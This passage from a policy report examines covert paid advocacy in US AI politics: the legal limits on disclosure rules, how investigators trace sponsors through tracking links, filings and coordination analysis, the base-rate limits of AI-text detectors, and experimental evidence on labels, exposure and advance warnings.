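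The two results differ partly because Ershov and colleagues counted posts while the Commission counted people, some of whom disclosed part of the time. Both show that the long-standing legal duty to label these commercial posts in the US and the EU does not by itself ensure that creators label them. Political creators face weaker duties, and some of their sponsors ask them not to disclose the sponsorship.

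### What the US Constitution allows

A US law as broad as the EU's would face a First Amendment challenge, because Americans have some right to speak and join groups anonymously. The Supreme Court developed this right in cases such as *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), where it stopped Alabama from obtaining the civil rights organisation's membership list. Members whose affiliation was known had lost jobs and faced threats of violence.

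*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) concerned Margaret McIntyre, who handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Supreme Court sided with her, seven to two, and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". But she had acted on her own and spent her own money, and the Court distinguished her from lobbyists, whose secret dealings with officials can suggest corruption.

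Courts have been much more willing to uphold disclosure of campaign money. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) upheld requirements to report donors to candidates, mainly because the reports inform voters and deter corruption. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) freed companies to spend without limit on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld requirements for disclaimers and donor reports. They reasoned that these help voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". The Court also noted that it had upheld disclosure by lobbyists in *Harriss*.

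Courts apply a test called exacting scrutiny to such laws. The government must show that the disclosure it demands is substantially related to a sufficiently important public interest. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court added that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to its purpose. California had required charities to give its attorney general the names of their largest donors, in confidence, to help it police fraud. The Court struck down the requirement, six to three. The state was collecting lists from tens of thousands of charities each year and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. It had also accidentally published nearly 2,000 of the confidential documents.

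*Bonta* did not overrule *Citizens United*, and it did not involve labels on political messages. California wanted donors' names for its own files, so it could not argue that the public needed them. Since *Bonta*, lower courts have mostly upheld election disclosure rules, including ones that require groups to name the donors behind them.

| Case | What the rule required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Gaspee Project v. Mederos* (2021) | Rhode Island groups that spend $1,000 on election messages must report donors and list the five largest on their advertisements | Upheld |
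| *No on E v. Chiu* (2023) | San Francisco advertisements must name a committee's main donors and those donors' own main donors | Court refused to block it |
| *Wyoming Gun Owners v. Gray* (2023) | A Wyoming group had to report donors whose gifts related to an election advertisement | Struck down as applied to the group |
| *Smith v. Helzer* (2024) | Alaska donors must quickly report large gifts and their true source | Court refused to block it |

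The Wyoming rule failed partly because the group could not tell which donors it had to name. A clearer law might have required it to name only those who gave for a particular purpose, although donors could then avoid being named by not stating a purpose. Much of the difference between a rule that courts will accept and one that sponsors cannot avoid comes from this trade-off.

Rules about bills have less certain legal support, because all four of these cases concerned elections. In the nearest case, *Citizens Union v. Attorney General of New York* (2019), a federal judge struck down a New York requirement that 501(c)(4) groups publish their donors of $1,000 or more if they spent more than $10,000 on certain messages about legislation or officials' positions. The judge found that the state's interest in informing voters was much weaker outside elections. However, federal appeals courts upheld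 the lobbying laws of Minnesota in 1985 and Florida in 1996, both of which covered appeals to the public. Those decisions predate *Bonta*, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on a modern grassroots lobbying law.

### Harassment of donors

Opponents of wider disclosure argue that publishing donors' names exposes them to retaliation. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only justice to vote against the disclosure rules in *Citizens United*, pointed to California's 2008 vote to ban same-sex marriage. Opponents of the ban used public records to make online maps of its donors, some of whom received threats or lost their jobs. In *Bonta*, the Court cited bomb threats, stalking and violence against people connected with the groups that had sued.

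Supporters of disclosure answer that groups facing real danger can ask for an exemption. The Court granted one to the Socialist Workers Party in 1982, after evidence of threats and government surveillance. But a group must usually prove the danger, and someone considering a first donation cannot know whether a court will grant the exemption. Justice Antonin Scalia defended disclosure in *Doe v. Reed* (2010), writing that standing up in public for one's political acts "fosters civic courage".

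The risk is real on both sides of the AI debate, given OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics and the attacks on Sam Altman. It better justifies protecting individuals who give modest sums than hiding a company that gives millions. A high disclosure threshold would mostly separate the two groups, though a wealthy individual who funds an unpopular cause would still be exposed.

A law requiring a notice on paid posts about bills would probably be more likely to survive a court challenge than one requiring full donor lists. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado rule that made people collecting petition signatures wear badges with their names, because it discouraged them from taking part. A creator's followers already know who is speaking, so a notice would add only the sponsor's name. Lawmakers would also be on safer legal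 ground putting the duty on sponsors and paid creators than on websites. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from making newspapers publish details of the political advertisements on their sites.

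## How hidden campaigns are traced

A duty to label paid posts has little effect unless someone can find the payments. Creators and agencies rarely reveal them, so reporters, regulators and researchers rely on the public traces a campaign leaves, such as links, website code, tax returns and repeated wording. They can usually identify who ran a campaign from these traces, but they generally need an inside document or witness to find out who paid for it.

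### The Urban Legend links

An agency that pays creators by results has to know which creator sent each visitor, so it gives every creator a personal link that passes through a tracking address before it reaches the promoted page. The redirect is almost instant, so readers don't notice it. Model Republic used these links to connect a set of posts, including attacks on "woke" AI companies and defences of chip sales to China, to the marketing company Urban Legend.

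A typical post contained a short link from Bitly, a public link-shortening service. Clicking it sent the browser to a tracking domain, with a code for the creator and the campaign in the address, and then to the article. Many of the final addresses contained a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Website owners use such tags to count the visitors each promoter sends. The more than 8,000 posts that Model Republic attributes to the company all share this tracking domain.

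Anyone can type a false tag into a link, so attributing the links to Urban Legend depends on several pieces of corroborating evidence. In 2022 WIRED identified another domain that the company used for its links, and those links already passed through the same tracking domain in 2021. A creator who told WIRED about a contract with Urban Legend had posted links of this kind. Every tagged page that named another source also named Urban Legend. One creator who had shared over a hundred of the links also invited followers to become "a paid influencer" and gave a referral link to the company. Another agency could in theory have used the same tracking system, but Model Republic found no sign of one.

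The links do not identify the client because they carry only what the agency, Urban Legend, needs to calculate fees. One code shows which creator to credit and another shows which job the click belongs to, but only the agency's own records match jobs to clients. The page a link leads to can suggest who the client is. One campaign promoted a page called "Woke AI Exposed" on the website of Consumers' Research, a conservative nonprofit. That group is the most likely client, though an ally could have paid to send readers there. A link to a news article is weaker evidence, because the client could be the news site, a company the article praises, or a group that wants a bill defeated.

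A link also cannot prove that the person who posted it was paid. According to Model Republic, Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now the FBI's director, posted Urban Legend links until November 2024, but the links do not show whether either man was paid.

### Website code, filings and ad libraries

Website code can reveal how a site's operators work, as it did with Acutus and its AI-written articles. It can also connect sites that look unrelated, because firms that build many sites tend to reuse templates and legal notices. Johnston found that Leading the Future's websites share many technical and legal features with those of other clients of Targeted Victory, the consultancy whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC. This is good evidence that one firm built them, but a web designer's clients may have nothing else in common. Domain registration records show when someone registered an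 address and occasionally who did, though most owners now keep their names private.

Researchers can also link new accounts to an old campaign through the sites those accounts promote. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) describes at least 12 accounts that promoted Good Samaritan, a site ranking the safety of American campuses. Meta and OpenAI had already tied the site to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm. According to CyberScoop, the two companies had traced much of an earlier network's activity to STOIC. Platforms can often trace campaigns further than outsiders can because they see login data and account records.

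Meta and OpenAI identified only the contractor. The *New York Times* later named Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs as the client, citing officials and documents, but the ministry denied it.

Tax returns sometimes reveal who funds a group that keeps its donors private. If a donor is itself a nonprofit, it has to list its larger grants on its own return. InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative research group, reports that the Stand Up Republic Foundation received $750,000 in 2019 from the Hopewell Fund, which passes on money from other donors. Anyone can search for such grants in Nonprofit Explorer, a free database. Its entries, such as ProPublica's *Fund For Constitutional Government*, draw on digitised returns that the tax authority processed in 2012 or later.

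The search ends when it reaches a fund that keeps its donors private. DeSmog, which reports on opposition to climate policy, describes a taped conversation between an undercover reporter and DonorsTrust, a fund that channels gifts to conservative causes. DonorsTrust confirmed that it could anonymously pass money from a fictional Middle Eastern oil and gas company to American climate sceptics. It later said that it takes only dollars drawn on US banks and had never accepted secret foreign donations. If the company had been real and made the donation, the fund's tax return would have listed the grants to the sceptics but not the company.

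Ad libraries, the archives in which Meta and Google publish the political advertisements they have sold, show the declared payer and approximate spending. They work well for tracing a super PAC that promotes its own page, but much less well for creators' paid posts, which appear only if someone also pays the platform to promote them. They also miss many advertisements that nobody declared as political, and they contain little new material from the EU.

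### Leaked briefs and subpoenas

A leaked brief can connect an agency to its client, which a tracking link doesn't do. SM4's messages to creators, for example, connected the agency to Build American AI. A reporter still has to check that a brief is genuine, and the brief doesn't show how many creators accepted the offer or who funds the client.

Courts and prosecutors can demand the missing records. New York's attorney general used internal documents to trace millions of fake net neutrality comments to an industry group, but her findings came four years after the comments were filed. Investigators also need a possible breach of the law before opening a case, and hidden advocacy about a bill often breaks no federal law.

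Companies can also subpoena the people tracing them. Johnston, one of the critics OpenAI subpoenaed, said the company asked the group to identify every former employee it had spoken to and disclose what was said, according to Landymore. Such a demand could discourage insiders from sending documents to a watchdog, even if a judge later narrowed it.

### Statistical tests for coordinated posting

When there are no documents, investigators can look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. In Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, Johnston describes a network of over 400 apparent fake accounts. After a damaging newspaper story about Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, six of them responded in nearly the same words. Dozens had replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favours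 limits on chip sales to China. X listed about 80% of the accounts as American but warned that the location might be wrong for nearly all of those.

Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. It also promoted one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests a contractor with several customers. Nvidia said it had tried and failed to identify the source. The evidence for a single operator is strong, but many people besides Nvidia profit from chip sales, and the posts do not show whether any of them was paying.

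Similar wording is weaker evidence of a paid campaign when the accounts belong to real people. In January 2026, many influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a Republican bill to create a review process for chip exports, starting the day after President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found signs that the posts came from a shared source and raised the question of whether the influencers were being paid. Political allies often circulate talking points for free, so a common script does not show that anyone was paid.

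Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, used software to look for accounts that posted or reposted the same message at almost the same time. Across all the campaigns in Twitter's public archive of influence operations, this test caught an average of 74% of a campaign's accounts, and ordinary users hardly ever behaved that way. But the archive contains only campaigns that Twitter had already discovered, which may be the clumsier ones.

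Detection gets worse on unfamiliar campaigns. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier to separate campaigns from legitimate Twitter communities. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of campaign activity caught, was 0.98 out of 1 on later activity by campaigns it had seen in training. The score fell to 0.71 on new campaigns, mainly because the classifier wrongly flagged more legitimate activity. The researchers concluded that the method needed more work before use at scale.

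### AI-text detectors and the base-rate problem

Detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Johnston used a commercial one, Pangram, and called its claim of a near-zero false-positive rate credible. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram independently and found error rates close to zero, even on short passages. Other detectors have done far worse. In OpenAI's own evaluation, its 2023 detector caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers.

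AI authorship is also weak evidence of a hidden sponsor. Plagiarism Today notes that NewsGuard's count of AI spam news sites grew from 277 in June 2023 to more than 3,700. A spam site may exist only to earn advertising income, and a real citizen may use a chatbot to write to an agency.

A detector with low error rates can still produce many false accusations when most of the texts are genuine. Suppose an agency receives 200,000 comments, of which 4,000 (2%) are AI-written fakes and the rest were written by real people without AI. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine comments will flag 3,600 fakes and 1,960 genuine comments, so about 35% of its flags will be wrong.

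In general, if $p$ is the share of comments that are fake, $s$ is the share of fakes that the detector catches and $f$ is its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is:

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + sp}$$

The table applies this formula to other versions of the same docket. The last row uses the error rates of OpenAI's withdrawn detector.

| Fakes in the docket | Fakes caught | Genuine comments flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
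|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 1,960 | 35% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.1% | 196 | 5% |
| 20% | 90% | 1% | 1,600 | 4% |
| 2% | 26% | 9% | 17,640 | 94% |

The same detector is therefore far more reliable on a docket full of fakes than on an ordinary one, and the agency does not know in advance which kind it has. It could reasonably use flags to choose which senders to contact, but deleting every flagged comment in the first row would discard comments from almost 2,000 people.

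### How sponsors adapt

*Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) warns that publishing detection methods can help operators hide their next campaign. Now that Model Republic has explained its method, Urban Legend or a competitor could use a new tracking domain for each campaign, or pay a flat fee and use no special link at all. The flat fee has a drawback, because clients who pay per click want to know who clicked. Acutus's operators could also have kept their editorial software out of visitors' browsers with ordinary care.

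A campaign's efforts to avoid enforcement can make its posts worse. Doppelganger, the Russian operation that impersonates news sites, quickly replaced many of the web domains that investigators exposed. But a threat report reproduced by ccinfo.nl, apparently Meta's, concludes that the operators' attempts to evade removal degraded their posts until an average user could not understand them. Meta has an interest in presenting its enforcement as effective, and the report acknowledges that many of the operation's brands remained active on X and Telegram.

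Language models have made repeated wording a less useful clue. Investigators can still compare when accounts post, whom they reply to and which links they share, though an operator can vary those too. An AI company can sometimes spot a campaign from the requests people make to its models, as OpenAI did with the Chinese accounts that attacked data centres. It cannot see the requests of an operator that runs its own model, as CopyCop does.

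There is also a mathematical limit on detectors. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, showed that

$$\text{share of AI text caught} \le \text{share of human text wrongly flagged} + d$$

where $d$ measures how different the two kinds of writing are, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. If models improved until $d$ was 0.1 for short comments, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human comments could catch at most 11% of AI ones. On the docket of 200,000, that would mean at most 440 correct flags alongside 1,960 wrong ones.

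Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that small differences between human and AI writing add up over longer texts or many samples, so detection remains possible unless the two become identical. Both results are sound, and together they suggest that detectors will work better on a news site with 94 articles, or an account with thousands of posts, than on a single three-sentence letter. In a mass campaign, agencies mostly receive short letters.

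### Who traces campaigns, and who pays them

Platforms hold the best data on hidden campaigns and decide what to share. In October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave outside researchers posts from six fake networks that had targeted the US midterms, three linked to China and three to Iran. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls that outside researchers' evidence supported some of the platforms' accounts of campaigns but not others. Researchers also found that some alarming networks had reached almost nobody, so DiResta cautions that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Twitter, now X, has since ended researchers' free access to its data. In 2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations, Stanford cut back the observatory where DiResta worked.

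Small nonprofits and reporters now do much of the tracing in the AI debate. Many of the published findings on hidden pro-industry campaigns come from The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, and other critics repeat them. For example, the Tech Oversight Project cited The Midas Project's research when it condemned Build American AI's creator campaign. Several organisations reporting the same link may therefore be relying on one investigation.

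Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, previously worked for animal welfare organisations. A podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks, covers how he applies that movement's watchdog tactics to AI companies. In 2024 he wrote on Manifund, a site where projects seek grants, that most of the group's money had come from individuals. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Johnston had heard that some institutions found such adversarial work hard to support because of the legal and reputational risk.

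*The Midas Project* states on its donation page that it accepts no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project* lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the source of a $31,000 grant. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The gift appears consistent with the policy, which does not mention investors, but it is relevant to anyone comparing the group's coverage of OpenAI and Anthropic. The group does not have to name its other donors on its public tax return.

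Funding has also become an issue for newsrooms. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI complained to NBC News about an article on OpenAI's legal demands to nonprofit critics. The reporter was paid by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in newsrooms. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, and the article mentioned the institute. NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell replied that it never directs coverage and that OpenAI had not addressed the article's findings. NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start, but the connection did not make the reporting wrong.

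A funder's views are more likely to affect a watchdog's choice of campaigns to investigate than its findings about whether a link redirects. Model Republic published the data behind its Urban Legend investigation, so sceptics can check the links themselves. Its choice of subjects is harder to check. The unidentified sponsor who paid ordinary people to call for tighter AI regulation in 2026 would be an obvious subject for the same methods.

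## What labels, exposure and advance warnings achieve

Tracing a campaign to its sponsor helps the public only if people hear about it and take it into account. They can learn who paid from a label on the message or a later news report, or they can be warned beforehand that such campaigns exist. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly in short experiments on subjects other than AI. The effects are smaller than supporters of disclosure might hope, and they depend heavily on what people are told.

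### Exposing a front group afterwards

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, followed 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest for four weeks. The study used three real front groups whose names hid their aims. The National Wetlands Coalition opposed limits on developing wetlands, Citizens for Better Medicare opposed federal control of drug prices, and Keep America Beautiful opposed regulation to reduce litter. For each group the researchers picked one of its actual corporate sponsors, respectively Exxon-Mobil, Merck and Pepsi-Cola.

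In the first week the students rated government action on all three issues, and the researchers assigned each student an issue on which that student already favoured government action. In the second week 116 students read a warning about front groups, and the other 88 read an unrelated magazine column about swearing in politics. In the third week everyone read a press release of about 440 words that drew on the front group's own website. In the fourth week everyone read a news story of similar length that exposed the group and named its sponsor.

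| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Week 1 | Week 3, after the front group's message | Week 4, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action, all students | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Support among students who read no warning | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
| Support among students who read the warning | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| Front group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Sponsor's reputation | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |

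The press release reduced support for government action by about a quarter of a point, or roughly 0.2 SD, and improved the front group's reputation. Views of the companies did not change significantly, because the students did not yet know the companies were involved. After the news story, support recovered almost completely, and the reputations of both the group and its sponsor fell to about half a point or more below their starting levels.

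Among students who had not read the advance warning, support fell by 0.38 points and then, after the front group was exposed, recovered by only 0.14, a little over a third of the loss. These students are more like an ordinary audience than those who had read the warning. Pfau and colleagues' conclusion that exposure "totally negates" a front group's influence is too strong, because the overall average includes both groups.

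The experiment also cannot show how much the press release changed students' minds, because every student read it. The paper's "control" group missed only the warning. The researchers had also selected students for their favourable views. Some people who give a high score one week are unusually enthusiastic that day, so on average the same people score a little lower the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain part of the fall from 5.57 to 5.31. A group that read only unrelated articles would have shown how much.

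Regression to the mean cannot explain the recovery in the fourth week, since it would have kept the scores down. But the effect of one press release may fade within a week anyway, and because every student read the news story, nobody can tell how much of the recovery would have happened without it. The damage to the companies' reputations is better evidence of the effect of exposure, because the researchers did not choose students for their views of Merck or Pepsi-Cola. Exposure seems to damage a sponsor's reputation more reliably than it reverses a press release's effect on opinions.

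Outside an experiment, a news story also has to reach the people who saw the campaign. Many followers of the parenting creators whom Build American AI hired have probably never read WIRED's report on them, and RJ Reynolds's role in its front group took a decade to become public. If a report reached one in ten of a campaign's audience and restored a third of the support lost among those readers, it would undo about 3% of the campaign's effect.

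Exposure can still stop a campaign by reaching a few people who matter to it, even if the wider audience never hears about it. Acutus published nothing after Tyler Johnston described how it worked, and two organisations left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they learned of OpenAI's role.

### Whether people notice a label

A label appears with the message, so it avoids the problem of reach, but people still have to read it. In *A Cue to Trust* (2024), Gordon, Stafford and Dommett showed 1,222 British adults four Facebook-style advertisements for an invented political party. Half the participants saw the advertisements with a bright yellow banner that gave the name of the payer, the amount spent and the personal data used for targeting. The researchers deliberately made the banner more conspicuous than Facebook's own labels.

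Only 52.7% of the people who saw the banner later remembered that the advertisements had said who paid for them. About 10% of those who saw no banner also said they remembered this, so the share who really noticed it was probably nearer 47%. Average trust in the party was 4.94 out of 7 both with and without the banner. The banner made no significant difference to how manipulative people found the advertisements, although a further analysis found weak evidence that it made some people more sceptical.

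People learned little from this label, because the party in the advertisement had also paid for it. In earlier experiments that Gordon and colleagues review, labels tended to make people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them. However, labels slightly raised an advertiser's credibility in one experiment, lowered it in another and had no effect in several more.

Even an informative label can leave a message just as persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read the same policy arguments under different authorship labels. The arguments concerned geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and social media platforms' legal liability. Telling readers that AI had written an argument did not make it less persuasive. A similar label on Acutus's articles might therefore have done little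 to reduce their influence, and it would not have told readers whether anyone had paid for them.

### Pleasant names and real donors

A political label usually names the organisation that placed the advertisement, and an unfamiliar name can help the sponsor. Washington Monthly's *Are Attack Ads by Independent Groups More Effective* (2012) describes an experiment in which Brooks and Murov attributed the same attack advertisement to a candidate, to an invented group called Citizens for a Better State Government, or to nobody. The group's version worked better than the candidate's because people turned against a candidate who attacked an opponent, although the group itself was no more persuasive.

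A neutral name can also lead people to accept a message they would reject from its real source. In *Online political adverts*, Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024) showed Labour and Conservative supporters in Britain three real Facebook advertisements, on climate change, sex education and shipbuilding. Each appeared under the name of one of the two parties or of an unfamiliar group such as "Atmospheric Rescue". People trusted an advertisement about one point more on a seven-point scale when it came from their own party than when it came from the rival party. Trust in advertisements from the unfamiliar groups fell in between.

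The shipbuilding advertisement was a real one, originally placed by Keep Britain Afloat, a group linked to the trade union Unite and through it to the Labour Party. Conservatives trusted it as much under that group's name as under their own party's. The neutral name did not help the climate advertisement with Conservatives in the first experiment, but it did in a repeat whose analysis the researchers had registered in advance. Effects in the repeat were smaller overall.

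A label that gives only the name "Build American AI" or "Jobs and Democracy PAC" could have the same effect. It would be accurate, but people who would discount a message from Andreessen or Anthropic might not discount a message with this label.

Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) tested whether naming a group's donors changes the effectiveness of its advertising in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*. They recruited 2,020 people online to watch a professionally made advertisement that attacked Mike Erickson, an invented state senator, on behalf of an invented group called USA Forward. The advertisement lowered Erickson's rating by more than a point on a five-point scale under every label.

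| Label | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Standard line naming USA Forward | No different from having no label |
| The same line, adding that the group does not disclose its donors | Generally ineffective |
| USA Forward's top donors and their gifts, up to $3 million | Somewhat weaker attack, but not significantly different from having no label |
| Erickson's opponent as the sponsor | Significantly less damage to Erickson's rating than with no label |

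The admission that the group hid its donors may have failed because it was too subtle. Naming the donors did better, with significantly more people still saying they would vote for Erickson, but the evidence for this is thin. The script also mentioned "special interests", which may have led every viewer to think about money, whatever the label.

An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers gave a clearer result. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that an unknown group's attack ad was more effective than a candidate's own, but lost that advantage once people learned about the group's donors. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones, so people may have been reacting to the reminder that someone was paying, regardless of who it was.

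A donor's identity probably matters more when people recognise the name and distrust it. Lesenyie reports in *Reading the Fine Print* that people generally accepted advice from unknown groups, but a significant number rejected an argument when the label named a sponsor they did not find credible. If so, naming OpenAI or Meta on a label would have more effect than naming an investor few voters have heard of.

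Baiocco (2020) argues in *Principles For Accurate And Effective Political Ad Disclaimers* that labels listing donors mislead, because they connect a group's general supporters with an advertisement they may never have seen and may disagree with. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes many disclosure rules, published the brief. If lawmakers insist on a list, Baiocco would include only donors who gave for that advertisement. This is fairer to donors, but it would keep the loophole for gifts with no stated purpose.

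Publicity may also put off small donors. *Disclosing disclosure* (2014) describes a planned field experiment in which congressional candidates in 2012 would have told potential donors that their gifts, addresses and employers would appear online. The experiment never took place because the candidates were afraid to tell donors this. Their fear is evidence that they expected donors to object, but the donors might not have minded.

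### Labels on creators' posts

Most of the evidence on creators' labels comes from commercial posts. Smith (2024), in *Influencer Dynamics*, collected the posts of 1,369 creators and found 9,697 cases of a creator uploading the same content to both Instagram and TikTok. Smith identified sponsored posts by tags such as "#ad", which in some pairs appeared on only one of the two posts. Sponsored Instagram posts received about 30% fewer likes than ordinary ones, or about 19% fewer after allowing for the effort that went into them.

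Because the paired posts were identical, the 19% drop roughly measures the label's own effect. Some of the drop may reflect how the platforms distribute labelled posts, and a like is not the same as being persuaded. Still, the result supports the song promoter's complaint that disclosure hurts a video's performance.

The wording of a disclosure also affects how people respond to it. In *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers’ Trust and Attitudes*, people trusted a product reviewer less if the review disclosed a payment or a sales commission, but they found a review that disclosed a free product as acceptable as one that disclosed nothing. A creator could therefore describe a sponsor's favours in a way that loses little trust.

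Some creators may benefit from being open about sponsorship. Li (2026), in *Signaling in Paid Product Placements*, argues that creators on the live-streaming site Twitch choose prominent sponsor labels strategically. A voluntary label may reassure viewers in a way that a compulsory one cannot, because everyone has to use the compulsory one.

Many voters say that a label on a paid political post would lower their trust in the creator. The Rainey Center's *Young voters get their politics from creators* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,017 registered voters, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. If a creator disclosed that a campaign had paid for a post, 47% said they would trust the creator less, 11% said more, 29% said it would make no difference, and 13% were unsure. Only 18% said that campaigns should be allowed to pay creators as long as the payments are disclosed.

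These answers are predictions about a hypothetical post, and people are often poor judges of what influences them. Only 13% said that a creator they followed for non-political content had ever changed their mind about an issue. Respondents also seemed wary of money in general, as 53% said they worried equally about campaigns paying creators and about creators earning money from the platform while they post about politics.

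If a label is meant to let followers discount a paid message, lower trust means that it is working. But creators who label sincere posts lose likes and trust that rivals keep by hiding the same fee, and most paid posts in the commercial market seem to go unlabelled. Weak enforcement therefore rewards concealment. According to Linzer and colleagues, California's watchdog imposed no fines when it closed its inquiry into the creators paid by Tom Steyer's campaign.

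Support for labelling rules also varies between groups. Conference notes on snurb.info, an academic blog, describe a February 2025 survey of about 900 US social media users in which conservatives and heavy consumers of creators' content were less likely to favour disclosure rules. The conservatives tended to assume that such rules would discourage free expression. In Smith's model, raising the cost of sponsored posts enough to cut their number by 25% reduced ordinary posts by only 2.7%. That is somewhat reassuring about commercial posts, but the model does not cover an amateur who stops posting about politics for fear of a legal complaint.

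### Warnings before the message

Inoculation is supposed to work by making people realise that someone may try to change their mind and by giving them practice at arguing back. Pfau and colleagues used a 648-word press release headed "Beware of Groups that Seek to Mislead" as their warning. It described front groups in general and did not rebut the arguments the students were about to read. The researchers attributed it to Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, a group they had made up.

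Support for government action fell by 0.17 points among students who had read the warning and by 0.38 among those who had not. By the fourth week, the warned students were slightly above their starting point, while the others were still 0.24 below theirs. Students were randomly assigned to read the warning, so regression to the mean should have affected both groups equally. That makes the comparison between the groups more trustworthy than the overall fall in support.

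The protection was small, and Pfau and colleagues call the warning's effects "relatively weak". The third-week result is borderline. They report a significance level below 0.01, but their test statistic corresponds to slightly more than 0.05, the usual cut-off. The fourth-week difference is statistically clearer. The warned students also thought no worse of the front group than the others did, so many of them may not have recognised it as the kind of group they had read about.

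In *Protecting Against Disinformation*, Boman (2023) tested more specific warnings on 534 people recruited online. They watched a real 30-second video in which Humane Watch attacked the Humane Society of the United States, an animal welfare charity. Boman describes Humane Watch as a shell for the Center for Consumer Freedom, which attacks critics of large companies. Before the video, 413 participants read one of four warnings from the charity, and the other 121 read no warning.

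All four warnings said that an attack was coming and answered some of its claims. One also explained what astroturfing is and what the organisation behind the video wanted, another stressed that readers were free to make up their own minds, and a third did both. Warned participants argued against the video more than the others did, averaging 4.73 compared with 4.05 on a seven-point scale, but were no angrier.

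Boman then combined anger and arguing back into one measure of resistance. Compared with no warning, only the two warnings with explicit details raised it significantly. People who resisted more also thought better of the charity after the video, even when Boman controlled for their earlier opinion of it. Participants' average rating of the charity still fell from 77 to 67 out of 100 after the video, although more than three quarters of them had read a warning.

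The experiment took about 20 minutes, and Boman acknowledges that it probably overestimates the real-life effect. But its results are consistent with experiments by Zerback and colleagues on fake comments, in which the only warning that worked was one that rebutted the specific arguments, and its effect soon wore off.

If the rebuttal accounts for most of a warning's effect, people may not need to hear about hidden sponsors. In *Ads and Editorials*, Lesenyie (2024) showed 327 students real advertisements about three past California ballot measures, on fees and taxes, public electricity companies and labels for genetically modified food. Some students first read a newspaper-style editorial opposing the advertisement's position, and some saw a version of the advertisement that named a major donor. The editorial changed support for all three measures, while naming the donor had small and inconsistent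 effects. The donors were groups chosen for their credibility, so the experiment does not show how naming a distrusted company would affect support.

### The remedies compared

These experiments used different messages, scales and audiences, so their effects can only be ranked roughly.

| Remedy | Size of effect | Duration | Main cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News story afterwards | Recovery of about a third of the lost support among unwarned students; clear damage to the sponsor | Measured only at once | An investigation that may never find the payer | Suspicion of similar but genuine groups |
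| Label naming the group | Usually none | Each time the message appears | Low | A pleasant name may add credibility |
| Label naming the main donors | Small, and absent in some tests | Each time the message appears | Rules that can trace money through several groups | Loss of privacy; donors linked to messages they did not choose |
| Label on a creator's post | 19% fewer likes on commercial posts | Each time the message appears | Finding unlabelled posts | Penalises creators who comply |
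| General warning | About 0.2 points less support lost | Two weeks in Pfau and colleagues' experiment | Low, but it has to come first | Possible distrust of genuine groups |
| Warning with a specific rebuttal | More arguing back; little effect without explicit detail | Short in the Zerback experiments | Predicting the argument and repeating the answer | Possible distrust of genuine groups |

A warning can spread cheaply, but only if someone knows a campaign is coming. Campaigns about AI are easier to anticipate than those on many other subjects, because the industry network has used the same few arguments about a patchwork of state laws and a race with China since 2025. Supporters of state laws could answer those arguments before the next vote without knowing who will pay for the next video. Opponents of the laws could do the same with arguments about catastrophe.

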